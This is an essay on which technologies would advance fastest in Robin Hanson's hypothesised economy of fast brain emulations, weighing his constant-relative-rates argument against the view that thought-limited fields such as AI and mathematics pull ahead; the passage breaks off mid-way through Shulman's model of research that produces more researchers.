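# Which technologies would advance fastest in an economy of fast emulated minds

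## What an economy of fast emulated minds is

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. Building one would require a scan fine enough to record the brain's cells and their connections, a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer big enough to run the result. It would not require understanding how brains produce thought. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to software in the magazine Extropy (1994): a programmer who knows the language of a program's code can move it to a new kind of machine without understanding how the program works.

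Emulations matter to an economy mainly because their owners could copy them. Once one emulated chemist has been trained, its owner could run a million copies, given enough hardware. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap and works out the consequences using standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences. In his scenario, emulations displace humans in most jobs, crowd into a few dense, hot cities, and work most of the time in virtual offices for wages near subsistence. Biological humans earn no wages and live fairly comfortably on what they own.

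Emulations in this world run at many speeds. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a mega-em at a million times. In one calendar day, a kilo-em experiences a thousand days, or about 2.7 years, of subjective time. Hanson takes the kilo-em as the typical worker.

He assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully redesign an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that conventional AI, meaning AI built by any method other than copying a brain, is less than halfway to human level when the first emulations arrive. The second assumption matters a great deal because capable conventional AI would compete with emulations for the same jobs.

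### Speed and price

Hanson expects the hardware cost of an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster, so a faster mind does not think more cheaply. If an emulation at human speed costs, say, one dollar an hour to run, then a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, costs a thousand dollars per calendar hour. It does a thousand hours of thinking in that time, so each subjective hour still costs a dollar.

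A firm with 24,000 dollars to spend on one day of thought could therefore rent a thousand emulations at human speed or a single kilo-em, and either would give it a thousand subjective days. The kilo-em can build each idea on the one before for 2.7 subjective years, while the thousand slower workers have to divide the job among themselves. Speed helps when work comes in long chains or when one mind has to keep track of many tasks, so Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast.

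The proportional rule has a limit at the slow end. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory, because the contents of the brain are no larger. If memory costs *m* per hour, computing at human speed costs *c* per hour, and the emulation runs at *s* times human speed, then

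cost per calendar hour = *m* + *c* × *s*

cost per subjective hour = *m*/*s* + *c*

An hour of thought costs about *c* for a fast emulation, however fast it runs, because the memory term is nearly zero. Memory makes up most of the cost of running a very slow emulation, so slowing it down further saves almost nothing.

Copying and competition make emulated labor cheap. Hanson's 1994 argument starts with an emulated contract lawyer who has an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can start with no money, because a lender can advance the price of the hardware against future wages. Each new copy faces the same choice and tends to make it the same way, because she is the same person. Copying stops only when the wage for contract lawyers has dropped to the least that any one capable emulation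 will accept. Wages fall this far even if most emulations refuse to copy themselves, as long as a few agree and nobody forcibly stops them.

In the book he estimates that once about a thousand people have been scanned and compete for jobs, and about a thousand useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. He says strong global regulation of copying could prevent this, but it would need a great deal of surveillance.

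The argument does not depend on speed. Emulations that ran no faster than people would push wages down in the same way, and a very fast emulation could be extremely expensive if its owner allowed no copies. The argument ties the wage to the price of hardware, so the wage would be high if hardware were expensive.

### Growth from more inputs and growth from better technology

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make everything else.

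A standard formula for an economy's output shows why that matters:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and so on), *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much capital contributes. If α is one third, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays fixed raises output by only 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because each worker has more machines than they can use well. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Human populations grow slowly, so today's economies resemble the first case and rely on a rising *A* to get much richer. An economy that manufactures its labour is in the second case, and it can keep doubling without any improvement in technology until it runs short of land, materials or energy.

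Growth can come from inputs, meaning more machines and workers of the kinds that already exist, or from innovation, meaning a higher *A*. Hanson holds that emulations would depend more on growth from inputs and that innovation would matter less to them than it does to people now, though it would still matter greatly. The growth rate alone therefore wouldn't show how fast technology was advancing. In principle, the economy could double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, with every machine still of the same design as before.

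How fast such an economy would double is disputed. Hanson bases his figure of a few weeks on the time factories today need to make their own mass in products and on the historical trend in growth rates. By his estimates, the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then a little over 60-fold. He had earlier applied this pattern to the future in the IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. In the passage Econlib (2008) quoted from it, a similar jump cuts the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months. A later post of his, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, gives a doubling time of "every few months or faster". Two earlier jumps are a very small sample from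 which to predict the size of a third.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, rejects the whole range. He thinks zoning, regulation, scarce resources and scarce locations would hold growth back, and he would be surprised if an economy of emulations even doubled today's growth rate. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson does not have. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. In his view, such obstacles delay the start of a new era, but a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the rest, which is a strong reason to remove them. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to accept what standard growth models imply once factories can make substitutes for workers. Hanson's reply is a fair answer to the claim that fast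 growth is impossible, but it does little to show that the economy would double in weeks rather than years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables covering 398 industries to calculate how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if machines did all the work and production methods stayed the same. With free labour, capital would double in 1.1 years if plants ran as much as they do now, and in six months if they ran every hour of the week. Adding the cost of robots and computing, poorer ores, a costlier power supply and construction delays raises the round-the-clock estimate to roughly nine months to 1.2 years, and it would be longer still if people consumed part of the output. *The industrial explosion* likewise estimates that self-copying would take about a year with current physical technology, and days or weeks at a later stage, when machines on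 a very small scale do the building.

These calculations concern robots and conventional AI, but they also apply to emulated workers, who need the same steel and power stations. If the calculations are roughly right, an economy of emulations using current manufacturing methods would double about every year, and Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks would require much better methods. The growth rate would then depend partly on which technologies had advanced.

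Speed by itself contributes little to this growth. Hanson calls the opposite belief a myth, and the pricing rule shows why. A kilo-em uses as much hardware as a thousand emulations at human speed and does about as much thinking. The extra growth comes mainly from manufactured labour, with some from stronger competition and the larger role of computers. Speed does change how fast growth seems to an emulation. A doubling time of one month is about 82 subjective years to a kilo-em, so it would see its economy change more slowly than people see theirs change today.

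### Relative rates of progress

An economy of emulations could devote far more thinking to research than ours does, and nearly everyone who takes the scenario seriously expects technology overall to improve faster in calendar time. It is much less clear how the improvement would vary by field.

A field's relative rate of progress is its rate of improvement divided by the average rate over all fields. For example, an imaginary economy has only two fields of technology. Field A doubles its performance every 5 years and field B every 20, which is 0.2 and 0.05 doublings a year. The average is 0.125, so the relative rates are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The table gives three invented outcomes after emulations arrive.

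| | A, doublings per year | B, doublings per year | Relative rate of A | Relative rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before emulations | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Both speed up 100-fold | 20 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| A speeds up 100-fold, B 10-fold | 20 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| A speeds up 25-fold, B 400-fold | 5 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If both fields speed up 100-fold, A still improves four times as fast as B, and technology develops as it does now, only faster. The constant-relative-rates assumption is that this holds across all fields, so each field's rate of improvement keeps the same ratio to the average, even though the rates differ between fields. We would expect the next outcome if A needs little besides thought while B has to wait for physical processes. B then improves ten times faster than it used to but falls far behind, because A now improves forty times as fast as B. In the last outcome,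 B improves faster than A, which might happen if changes in which inputs are cheap and which are expensive made B much more worth improving than before.

Which of these an economy of fast emulated minds would resemble determines what technologies its inhabitants have when the economy reaches a given size, including whether their medicine and power stations keep pace with their software.

### How far off the premise is

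As of late 2026, the largest attempt at a model of a human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse scan, and gave each neuron a fraction of the connections that a real one has. Schons argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, a treatment of hormones and of certain cells other than neurons, an accurate model of neural activity, and rules for how the wiring changes with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these. For example, a simulated fly brain of 139,255 neurons that the company Eon Systems showed in March can make a virtual body walk and groom itself but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies'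 *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain is only beginning, that it plans to collect data for five years, and that there are doubts about its feasibility.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, gives the most detailed recent estimate of what an early human emulation would cost to run if someone managed to make one. The estimate starts from figures in Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Updating 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections ten thousand times a second would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second. But neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that computes only when a signal arrives needs a small fraction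 of that arithmetic. Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The state of all the connections takes up roughly one to three and a half petabytes, and an H100, a chip used in many AI data centres, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At two dollars per chip per hour, a middling figure of 20,000 chips would cost 40,000 dollars an hour.

Such an emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes about 11 of them. At ten times, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. A kilo-em would have a tenth of a microsecond per step, far less than a message takes to cross the network and return. More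 chips of the same sort would not help, so kilo-ems would need a different kind of machine, perhaps the specialised emulation hardware that Hanson assumes.

At between one and five times human speed, 40,000 dollars buys one to five hours of thought, at 8,000 to 40,000 dollars apiece. With a skilled human at 200 dollars an hour, the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much. (The spread in this figure is Grace's point about memory again. Memory sets the size of the machine, so the first few multiples of speed come nearly free, and the proportional rule takes hold only when arithmetic dominates the cost.)

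The more serious objection in the post is that emulations would have to compete with conventional AI. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. djbinder expects conventional AI to match human abilities well before then, probably within five to ten years, and to remain cheaper afterwards. Evolution shaped the brain under tight chemical constraints, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, so a faithful copy would reproduce its inefficiencies. AI models already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours at 40,000 dollars an hour. Researchers might be able to compress emulations, though djbinder could not say by how much and still considers them "unlikely to ever be competitive with purpose-built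 AI for cognitive work".

The complaint about today's price is the weaker of the two, because chips and simulation methods can both improve a great deal. Cheaper chips wouldn't help emulations compete with AI, though, because they would make AI cheaper too. Hanson's scenario avoids this problem only by assuming that conventional AI is less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, which was much easier to accept in 2016 than it is now.

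The question of which technologies would advance fastest is therefore conditional, and the condition would be hard to meet. For an hour of emulated thought to cost two dollars, for example, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 4,000 to 20,000, or 12 to 14 halvings. To go from five times human speed to a thousand times, the hardware would have to complete each step of the simulation 200 times faster. Even someone who thinks this unlikely can ask how different fields of technology would fare if it happened.

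## The case that every field keeps its relative rate

Hanson made the fullest case for assuming that fields keep their relative rates of progress in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was answering readers who accepted that emulations might come first but thought human-level conventional AI would appear a few hours later, making the era of emulations too short to be worth studying. He replied that almost anything that sped up AI research would speed up other research too, so the whole economy would grow a great deal before AI reached human level.

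### The ladder of growth

Hanson pictures growth as a ladder that all of technology climbs together, with one rung for each doubling of the economy. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Today's economy grows mainly through innovation, so it doubles only when its abilities, averaged over all sectors, have doubled.
2. A field with a steady relative rate therefore covers the same distance with every doubling. If it covers a twentieth of the distance to some goal in one doubling, it needs twenty doublings for the whole distance.
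3. Emulations speed up innovation by about the same factor in every field.
4. The field therefore needs as many doublings after emulations arrive as it would have needed without them, although each doubling takes much less time.

The second claim is simple arithmetic once the rates are steady. The third is the assumption that relative rates stay constant, and the conclusion depends on it. Hanson introduces this assumption with an "if" and then defends it by going through the reasons people give for thinking AI would be a special case.

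His example is conventional AI. Suppose it would take three centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. That is 20 doublings of the economy at today's 15 years per doubling. If emulations arrive when AI is halfway there, 10 doublings remain. At one doubling a month, those take ten months instead of 150 years. AI research is then 180 times faster in calendar time, but human-level AI still arrives only after the economy has grown about a thousandfold.

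Halfway is a cautious assumption for arguing that the era would be long, because Hanson expected emulations within roughly a century. That is fewer than seven doublings at today's pace and would leave thirteen to go.

A kilo-em would live through about 830 subjective years in those ten months. Hanson estimates at least a thousand, because he expects typical emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling of the economy. The number of doublings stays the same if each one takes longer. If the economy doubled once a year, as the estimates based on current factories suggest, human-level AI would take ten years.

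The first claim in the argument describes today's economy better than it describes an economy of emulations, which could double just by manufacturing more workers and machines. Hanson allows for this. If half of growth comes from added inputs, the economy doubles twice for every rung of innovation, and ten rungs stretch over twenty doublings. A formula covers these cases:

doublings needed = *N* / (*r* × *g*)

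*N* is the number of rungs the field still had to climb at its old relative rate, *r* is the factor by which emulations change that relative rate (1 if they don't change it), and *g* is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation. With *N* = 10, the formula gives these results.

| | *r* | *g* | Doublings needed | Time at one a month | Time at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rate unchanged, all growth from innovation | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |
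| Half of growth from added inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 months | 20 years |
| AI's relative rate doubles | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 months | 5 years |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |

Hanson's case for a long era can therefore hold even if the assumption is off by a fairly large amount. If half of growth comes from inputs, AI would have to pull ahead of the average field by a factor of 20 to reach human level within a single doubling.

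### Why progress would speed up everywhere

Some of the benefits that emulations would bring to AI research would extend to all research. Working emulations would be cleverer than the average human worker, and cleverness probably helps innovation more than it helps routine production. Hanson answers that this would speed up innovation overall without changing AI's relative rate, since chemists and logistics planners would be cleverer too. He replies similarly to the suggestion that someone could set a million mega-ems to work on AI. He says this would be enormously expensive, and that the same mega-ems could speed up any other field that physical processes don't hold back.

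His next reason is that most useful innovation happens outside formal research. He treats this as well known and gives no figures. On this view, much improvement comes from people who make and use things, such as a plant operator who finds a better order for the steps of a process or hospital staff who rearrange their wards. If formal research supplies a fifth of a field's progress, doubling what the researchers contribute raises total progress by only 20 percent.

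This reason supports the claim that fields keep their relative rates more than Hanson spells out. If innovation is largely a by-product of making and using things, a field improves as people produce more with it, and doublings of the economy measure how much people produce. That would explain why fields advance together. It works less well for a field whose output grows much faster than the rest of the economy, because the people in that field also get more practice.

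Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives some indirect support. It argues that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could also do most other jobs, and that automating all those jobs would probably create much more value than automating research alone. The same should hold for emulations, which can do any desk job that the original person could. But this argument is about where economic value comes from, and owners could put most of their emulations into ordinary work and still have enough left to multiply the research labour in a few fields many times.

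Hanson also argues from differences between countries. Formal researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so if useful innovation rose in proportion to their number, every country would be drastically underinvesting in them. A country that spent more on research would then be expected to grow much faster than its neighbours. But he sees little relation between research spending and growth, though he grants that studies vary and there could be a modest effect.

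This evidence is weaker than it looks. A country that does little research can grow by using discoveries made elsewhere, so research could matter a great deal to the world while explaining little of the difference between countries. The comparison also covers each country's total research spending, so it cannot show what would happen if one field got a thousand times more researchers while neighbouring fields got ten times more.

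Growth has been fairly steady, although a larger economy has more resources for innovation and so might be expected to grow ever faster. Hanson infers that something offsets the extra resources, for example that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Computer chips fit this pattern. The number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling about every two years, but Bloom and colleagues, whose work the OECD summarises, found that the research effort behind each doubling had grown nearly twentyfold. Hanson adds that where people have measured how progress varies with the number of researchers, it looks closer to proportional to the square root of that number than to the number itself.

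More recent work on firms supports Hanson's observation that more research spending has not bought much faster growth overall, but it casts doubt on his explanation. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, describes a study by Fort and coauthors which found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to, and turn ideas into growth about as well as before. Yet a large rise in innovation spending has not produced booming growth, which the study attributes to growth trends that all firms share. If the returns within firms are holding up, a field that received far more research than the others might well advance faster than they do.

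### The exceptions Hanson grants

Hanson allows that emulations would help AI research in two special ways. First, researchers could inspect an emulated brain in detail, alter its circuits and observe the effects. He doubts this would help much, because a brain is probably like a stranger's tangled code, which is hard to learn programming from. He thinks that, even with this help, AI would advance less than twice as fast as other fields.

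Second, AI research depends less than most fields on slow physical processes. The size of this advantage depends on how many other fields those processes hold back. Suppose emulations speed up most innovation by a factor *F*, but physical processes limit a share *p* of it so severely that it hardly speeds up. The average speed-up is then about (1 − *p*) × *F*, and an unhindered field's rate relative to the average rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is about 1.3 if *p* is a quarter, 2 if *p* is a half, and 10 if *p* is nine tenths. Hanson assumes that only a modest fraction of fields would face severe limits, since fields with milder limits could spend money to get round them.

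Even with both exceptions, he estimates AI's advantage at less than a factor of two. He then offsets it with a factor of two in the other direction, for two reasons. AI progress has depended partly on better hardware, and he expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, relative to other technologies, than it had in the past. He also expected innovation to contribute a smaller share of economic growth. He estimates that these effects roughly cancel, and that the era of emulations still lasts for many doublings.

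However, only the first of these two offsets affects which technologies would be ahead. Slower hardware progress would reduce AI's rate relative to other fields. Extra growth from inputs changes only how many times the economy doubles while technology advances a given amount, so it makes the era longer without changing how fast fields advance relative to one another.

A factor of two also matters much more to an engineer choosing between two technologies than it does to Hanson. Suppose a field's performance used to double with each rung, and emulations double the field's relative rate. Its performance now doubles twice per rung, so after ten rungs it is about a thousand times better than the constant-relative-rates assumption would predict. That difference could decide the engineer's choice. Hanson could call the same factor of two a minor correction, because it only halves the number of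 doublings before AI reaches human level.

Hanson gives a reason to think that each of these factors is modest, but his figure of two is a judgement about their size, not a calculation.

### A default that needs few guesses

The assumption also appeals to forecasters because they need only the past rates and the growth of the economy to use it. Otherwise, they would have to estimate a separate speed-up for batteries, vaccines, steelmaking and every other field, and errors in those estimates would carry over into the rest of their description of an emulation economy. In his book, Hanson chooses parameters that are either the most likely or simple enough to support further analysis, and constant relative rates would qualify on simplicity alone.

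Assuming that every field keeps its relative rate is at least a more sensible default than assuming that each keeps its old speed in calendar time. If fields kept their old speed, AI in Hanson's example would still need 150 years. An economy that doubled every month would double 1,800 times in that period, which is physically impossible. Measuring progress in economic doublings avoids this problem because technology and output speed up together.

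A forecaster could instead assume that each field keeps its old rate of progress per hour of research labour. If an economy of emulations put a thousand times as many hours into AI each year, the remaining 150 years of work would take less than two months, or about two monthly doublings. The same past record therefore yields 1,800 doublings, ten or two, depending on what the forecaster holds constant.

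The host of the Doom Debates podcast raises a version of this problem in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson plots economic output against time and lets the doubling time drop suddenly when a new era begins. The host points out that one could also plot output against the amount of problem-solving behind it, and that smarter machines might then produce much faster growth.

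*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more broadly to extrapolating from past trends. The standard example in favour of the practice is the planning fallacy, in which people who look closely at their own project predict it will take a month when similar projects have usually taken a year. According to the post, this example shows that we should correct for a known bias, not that past trends are a reliable guide in general. This is fair, but forecasters need a starting point, and constant relative rates are a reasonable one for a field about which we know nothing in particular. They give us little reason to ignore specific evidence about a field.

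### The forecast for conventional AI

A reader commented under Hanson's post that it has "aged badly", which is certainly true of his claim that conventional AI was centuries away. The claim came from an informal poll that Hanson began in 2012, after attending a conference on probability in AI, and described in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked people who had worked in a branch of AI for twenty years how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. He told them to judge the branch as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they could not pick out areas that had since done well.

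His own estimate was 5 to 10 percent of the distance every twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and the colleagues he asked at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, and the worked example's three centuries is the middle of that range. The best demonstration he saw that week was a program that described short videos in a sentence. Judges rated 27 percent of its sentences true, and 8 percent relevant and important enough to count as describing a salient event. He thought this was "actually pretty impressive", given how hard the problem was.

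The *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, lists the answers Hanson gathered up to 2017. It has only sixteen entries, with percentages ranging from less than half a percent, for explanations that people can understand, to 20 percent, for natural language processing. Two researchers said that programs had passed human level in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet many conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years earlier.

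The method's results also depended heavily on who answered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same extrapolation to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers and gets 36 years for human-level AI. Researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield gave answers that imply 142 years. At 15 years per doubling, these are about 2.4 and 9.5 doublings, compared with 20 in Hanson's example. If emulations had arrived halfway through the 2.4 doublings, they would have had a little over one doubling before human-level AI caught up, even with every field keeping its relative rate. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents also said that progress was accelerating.

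For years, Hanson expected human-level AI to take a long time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the AI boom at the time did not look different from earlier ones, and that most innovation consists of "lots of little things". In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that a single team inventing general AI all at once would be a far bigger jump than research usually produces. He raised his confidence that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to an actual future from at least 5 percent to 80 percent. In the Doom Debates discussion, he still thought that human-level AI might take a hundred years.

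These estimates are now out of date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who by September 2026 no longer expected that anyone would ever need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson thinks the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, for example. Progress has been uneven within AI as well as between AI and other fields.

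Hanson has a partial defence. According to the Doom Debates host, Hanson judges progress by how many human jobs machines have taken over, and AI has come less far by that measure. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, likewise hold that AI capabilities are already exploding but that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. But the poll asked about abilities, so a defence based on jobs answers a different question. It also separates AI's progress from economic growth, although the ladder was supposed to connect them.

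The failed forecast doesn't undermine the logic of the ladder. If a field needs *N* rungs, it still needs *N* rungs after every field speeds up equally, whether *N* is 20 or 2. The failure also doesn't show how emulations would affect relative rates, since no emulations exist. The claim that innovation comes in small pieces may still be right, because many small improvements can follow one another quickly.

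The record does weaken the idea that relative rates are steady enough to extrapolate. Between 2012 and 2026, about long enough for the world economy to double once, AI should have covered about a twentieth of the distance to human ability on Hanson's figures. If it covered half, it moved ten times faster relative to the economy than he had assumed. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes a preliminary estimate that the American AI sector's output was worth about 250 billion dollars in 2025 and was growing about 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. Output growing at that rate increases 27-fold each year, which is nearly five doublings and about 70 times the doubling rate of the world economy. The comparison exaggerates the gap in technology, because the estimate includes growth in the amount of AI that people use and because ordinary economic statistics make smaller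 adjustments for quality. Even so, a field growing that fast is no longer advancing in step with the others.

On a more charitable reading, the relative rate hardly changed and the researchers misjudged how far the field had to go. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years and has to reach 100 to match a human. Twenty years before the end it stands at about 6, and an expert would say it had come 6 percent of the way. Extending that in a straight line gives a total of more than three centuries, when only twenty years remain. On this reading the poll gave Hanson the wrong *N*, and the assumption that relative rates stay constant could still hold. Faster progress near the end would fit the acceleration that most respondents reported in 2016, but it would not by itself explain the rapid growth of the AI sector, which also drew in a great deal of money and equipment.

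Investors could concentrate on AI in this way without any emulated workers. The owners of emulated researchers could do the same with any field with a large enough expected return, and the ladder argument doesn't rule this out. Hanson has to answer that the extra researchers would soon achieve very little, or that the field would need advances elsewhere before it could go much further.

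## The case that fields limited by thinking pull ahead

Research requires thought, instruments, materials and time for things to grow, cool or wear out. Emulations would make thought faster and cheaper, but at first they would leave the other requirements unchanged. A field that needs almost nothing but thought would get nearly the whole benefit, while one that has to wait for crops or reactors would gain only on the thinking part of its work. Because fields depend on thought in different proportions, they would not all speed up by the same factor.

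Hanson accepts this mechanism but estimates that it gives AI research an advantage of less than a factor of two. His figure compares a fast field with the average of all fields, and if most fields are fast, the average is fast too. He assumes that only a modest share of fields face severe physical limits. If that share is a quarter, and those fields speed up 10-fold while the others speed up 1,000-fold, the average speed-up is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 10, or about 750, assuming every field advanced at the same rate before. The fast fields then advance at 1.33 times the average rate, well within Hanson's factor of two, but the slow fields advance at only 0.013 times the average rate. In the time the average technology takes to double its performance ten times, the fast ones double theirs about 13 times and the slow ones complete about an eighth of one doubling.

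In this example the fast fields advance 100 times as fast as the slow ones, so one can accept Hanson's estimate and still expect some fields to advance much faster than others.

### Fields that need little besides thought

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this kind of uneven acceleration from AI systems that can do the work of human researchers. They think progress would speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and would be "less explosive" in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy particle physics and drug development.

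MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the thinking done by AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold while the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. Once AI systems contribute as much as human researchers, total research effort grows at close to the AI rate. They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort, even with diminishing returns. Because experiments and equipment would slow progress, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.

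They argue that abundant thought could reduce the need for experiments. Researchers could go back over old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the most informative experiments to run. Their example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They say this matches, in some ways, millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, so it depended on a large stock of past laboratory work. Even so, a laboratory subject could join the fast group if its researchers can use thought to avoid most of their experiments.

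Much of this applies to emulations too, since it depends only on thought becoming plentiful. The tenfold yearly fall in cost does not carry over, because it comes from better ways of training and running AI models. An emulation copies a finished brain that, on Hanson's assumptions, nobody can redesign beyond a few tweaks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI systems to become cleverer than any person, partly because developers can build them for research, while the human brain did not evolve for it. An emulation would keep the brain's limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system that trains for the equivalent of a million years on one new branch of mathematics. A mega-em would live through a million years in one calendar year, but with human memory and patience.

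The growth in hardware does carry over and may be enough. At 2.5-fold a year, hardware grows about 9,500-fold in a decade, close to the 10,000-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse require when they allow for experiments. If hardware grew only as fast as the economy, and the economy doubled every month, research effort could grow 10,000-fold in a little over 13 months. If the economy doubled every year, research effort would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years, which meets their basic requirement but not the higher one. Each of these periods begins when emulated researchers as a group already do as much research as human ones.

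### Emulated researchers as designers of AI

In a narrower version of the argument, conventional AI is the field that would pull ahead. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that if human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), emulated researchers can design it faster. She concludes that a world of emulations would not last and would lead either to such an AI or to a lasting halt in research.

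Salamon also gives an example of how much time speed could add. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before the next country. If the leader in a race to build advanced AI had a similar lead, got emulations first, and could run them at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years before the rival caught up. She meant this as time for safety work, which teams in a close race might skip.

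The four thousand years measure the leader's thinking against that of a rival who still works at human speed. They don't show whether AI would advance faster than other technologies, because the same kilo-ems could spend the time on batteries or bridge design. AI would pull ahead of those fields only if it depended more on thought than they do.

Another of Salamon's points casts some doubt on that. To an emulation, computers don't seem to get faster, because a faster chip speeds up the researcher as much as the program. She considers this an advantage, since emulated researchers could more easily keep track of the AI programs they experimented with. But they would also wait a long time for results. If a large AI model takes three months to train, a kilo-em waits 250 subjective years for it. It could spend those years on theory or small trials, but AI has not advanced by theory alone. MacAskill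 and Moorhouse estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010, or about 2.2 doublings, while better algorithms have contributed about 1.6 doublings a year. More thinking would speed up the algorithms directly, but it would increase the computation only through chip factories, power stations and the money to pay for them, so the argument fits pure mathematics better than AI.

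### Research that produces more researchers

Shulman had made a stronger argument in November 2008, in a debate on Hanson's blog that Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson had described a scenario in which the first emulation would be expensive, and its makers would cut corners and check that it stayed sane. They would soon find savings of several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard to find. He expected the faster emulations to go to "priority projects", such as improving emulation software and computer chips, which would already make progress unequal across fields, at least for a while.

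Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He pictured a project with a few thousand engineers. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can run millions of copies, and it is limited by computing hardware instead of the number of experts. Any software improvement then lets the same hardware run more engineers, who can improve the software further.

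He described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge then grows at the rate

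d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

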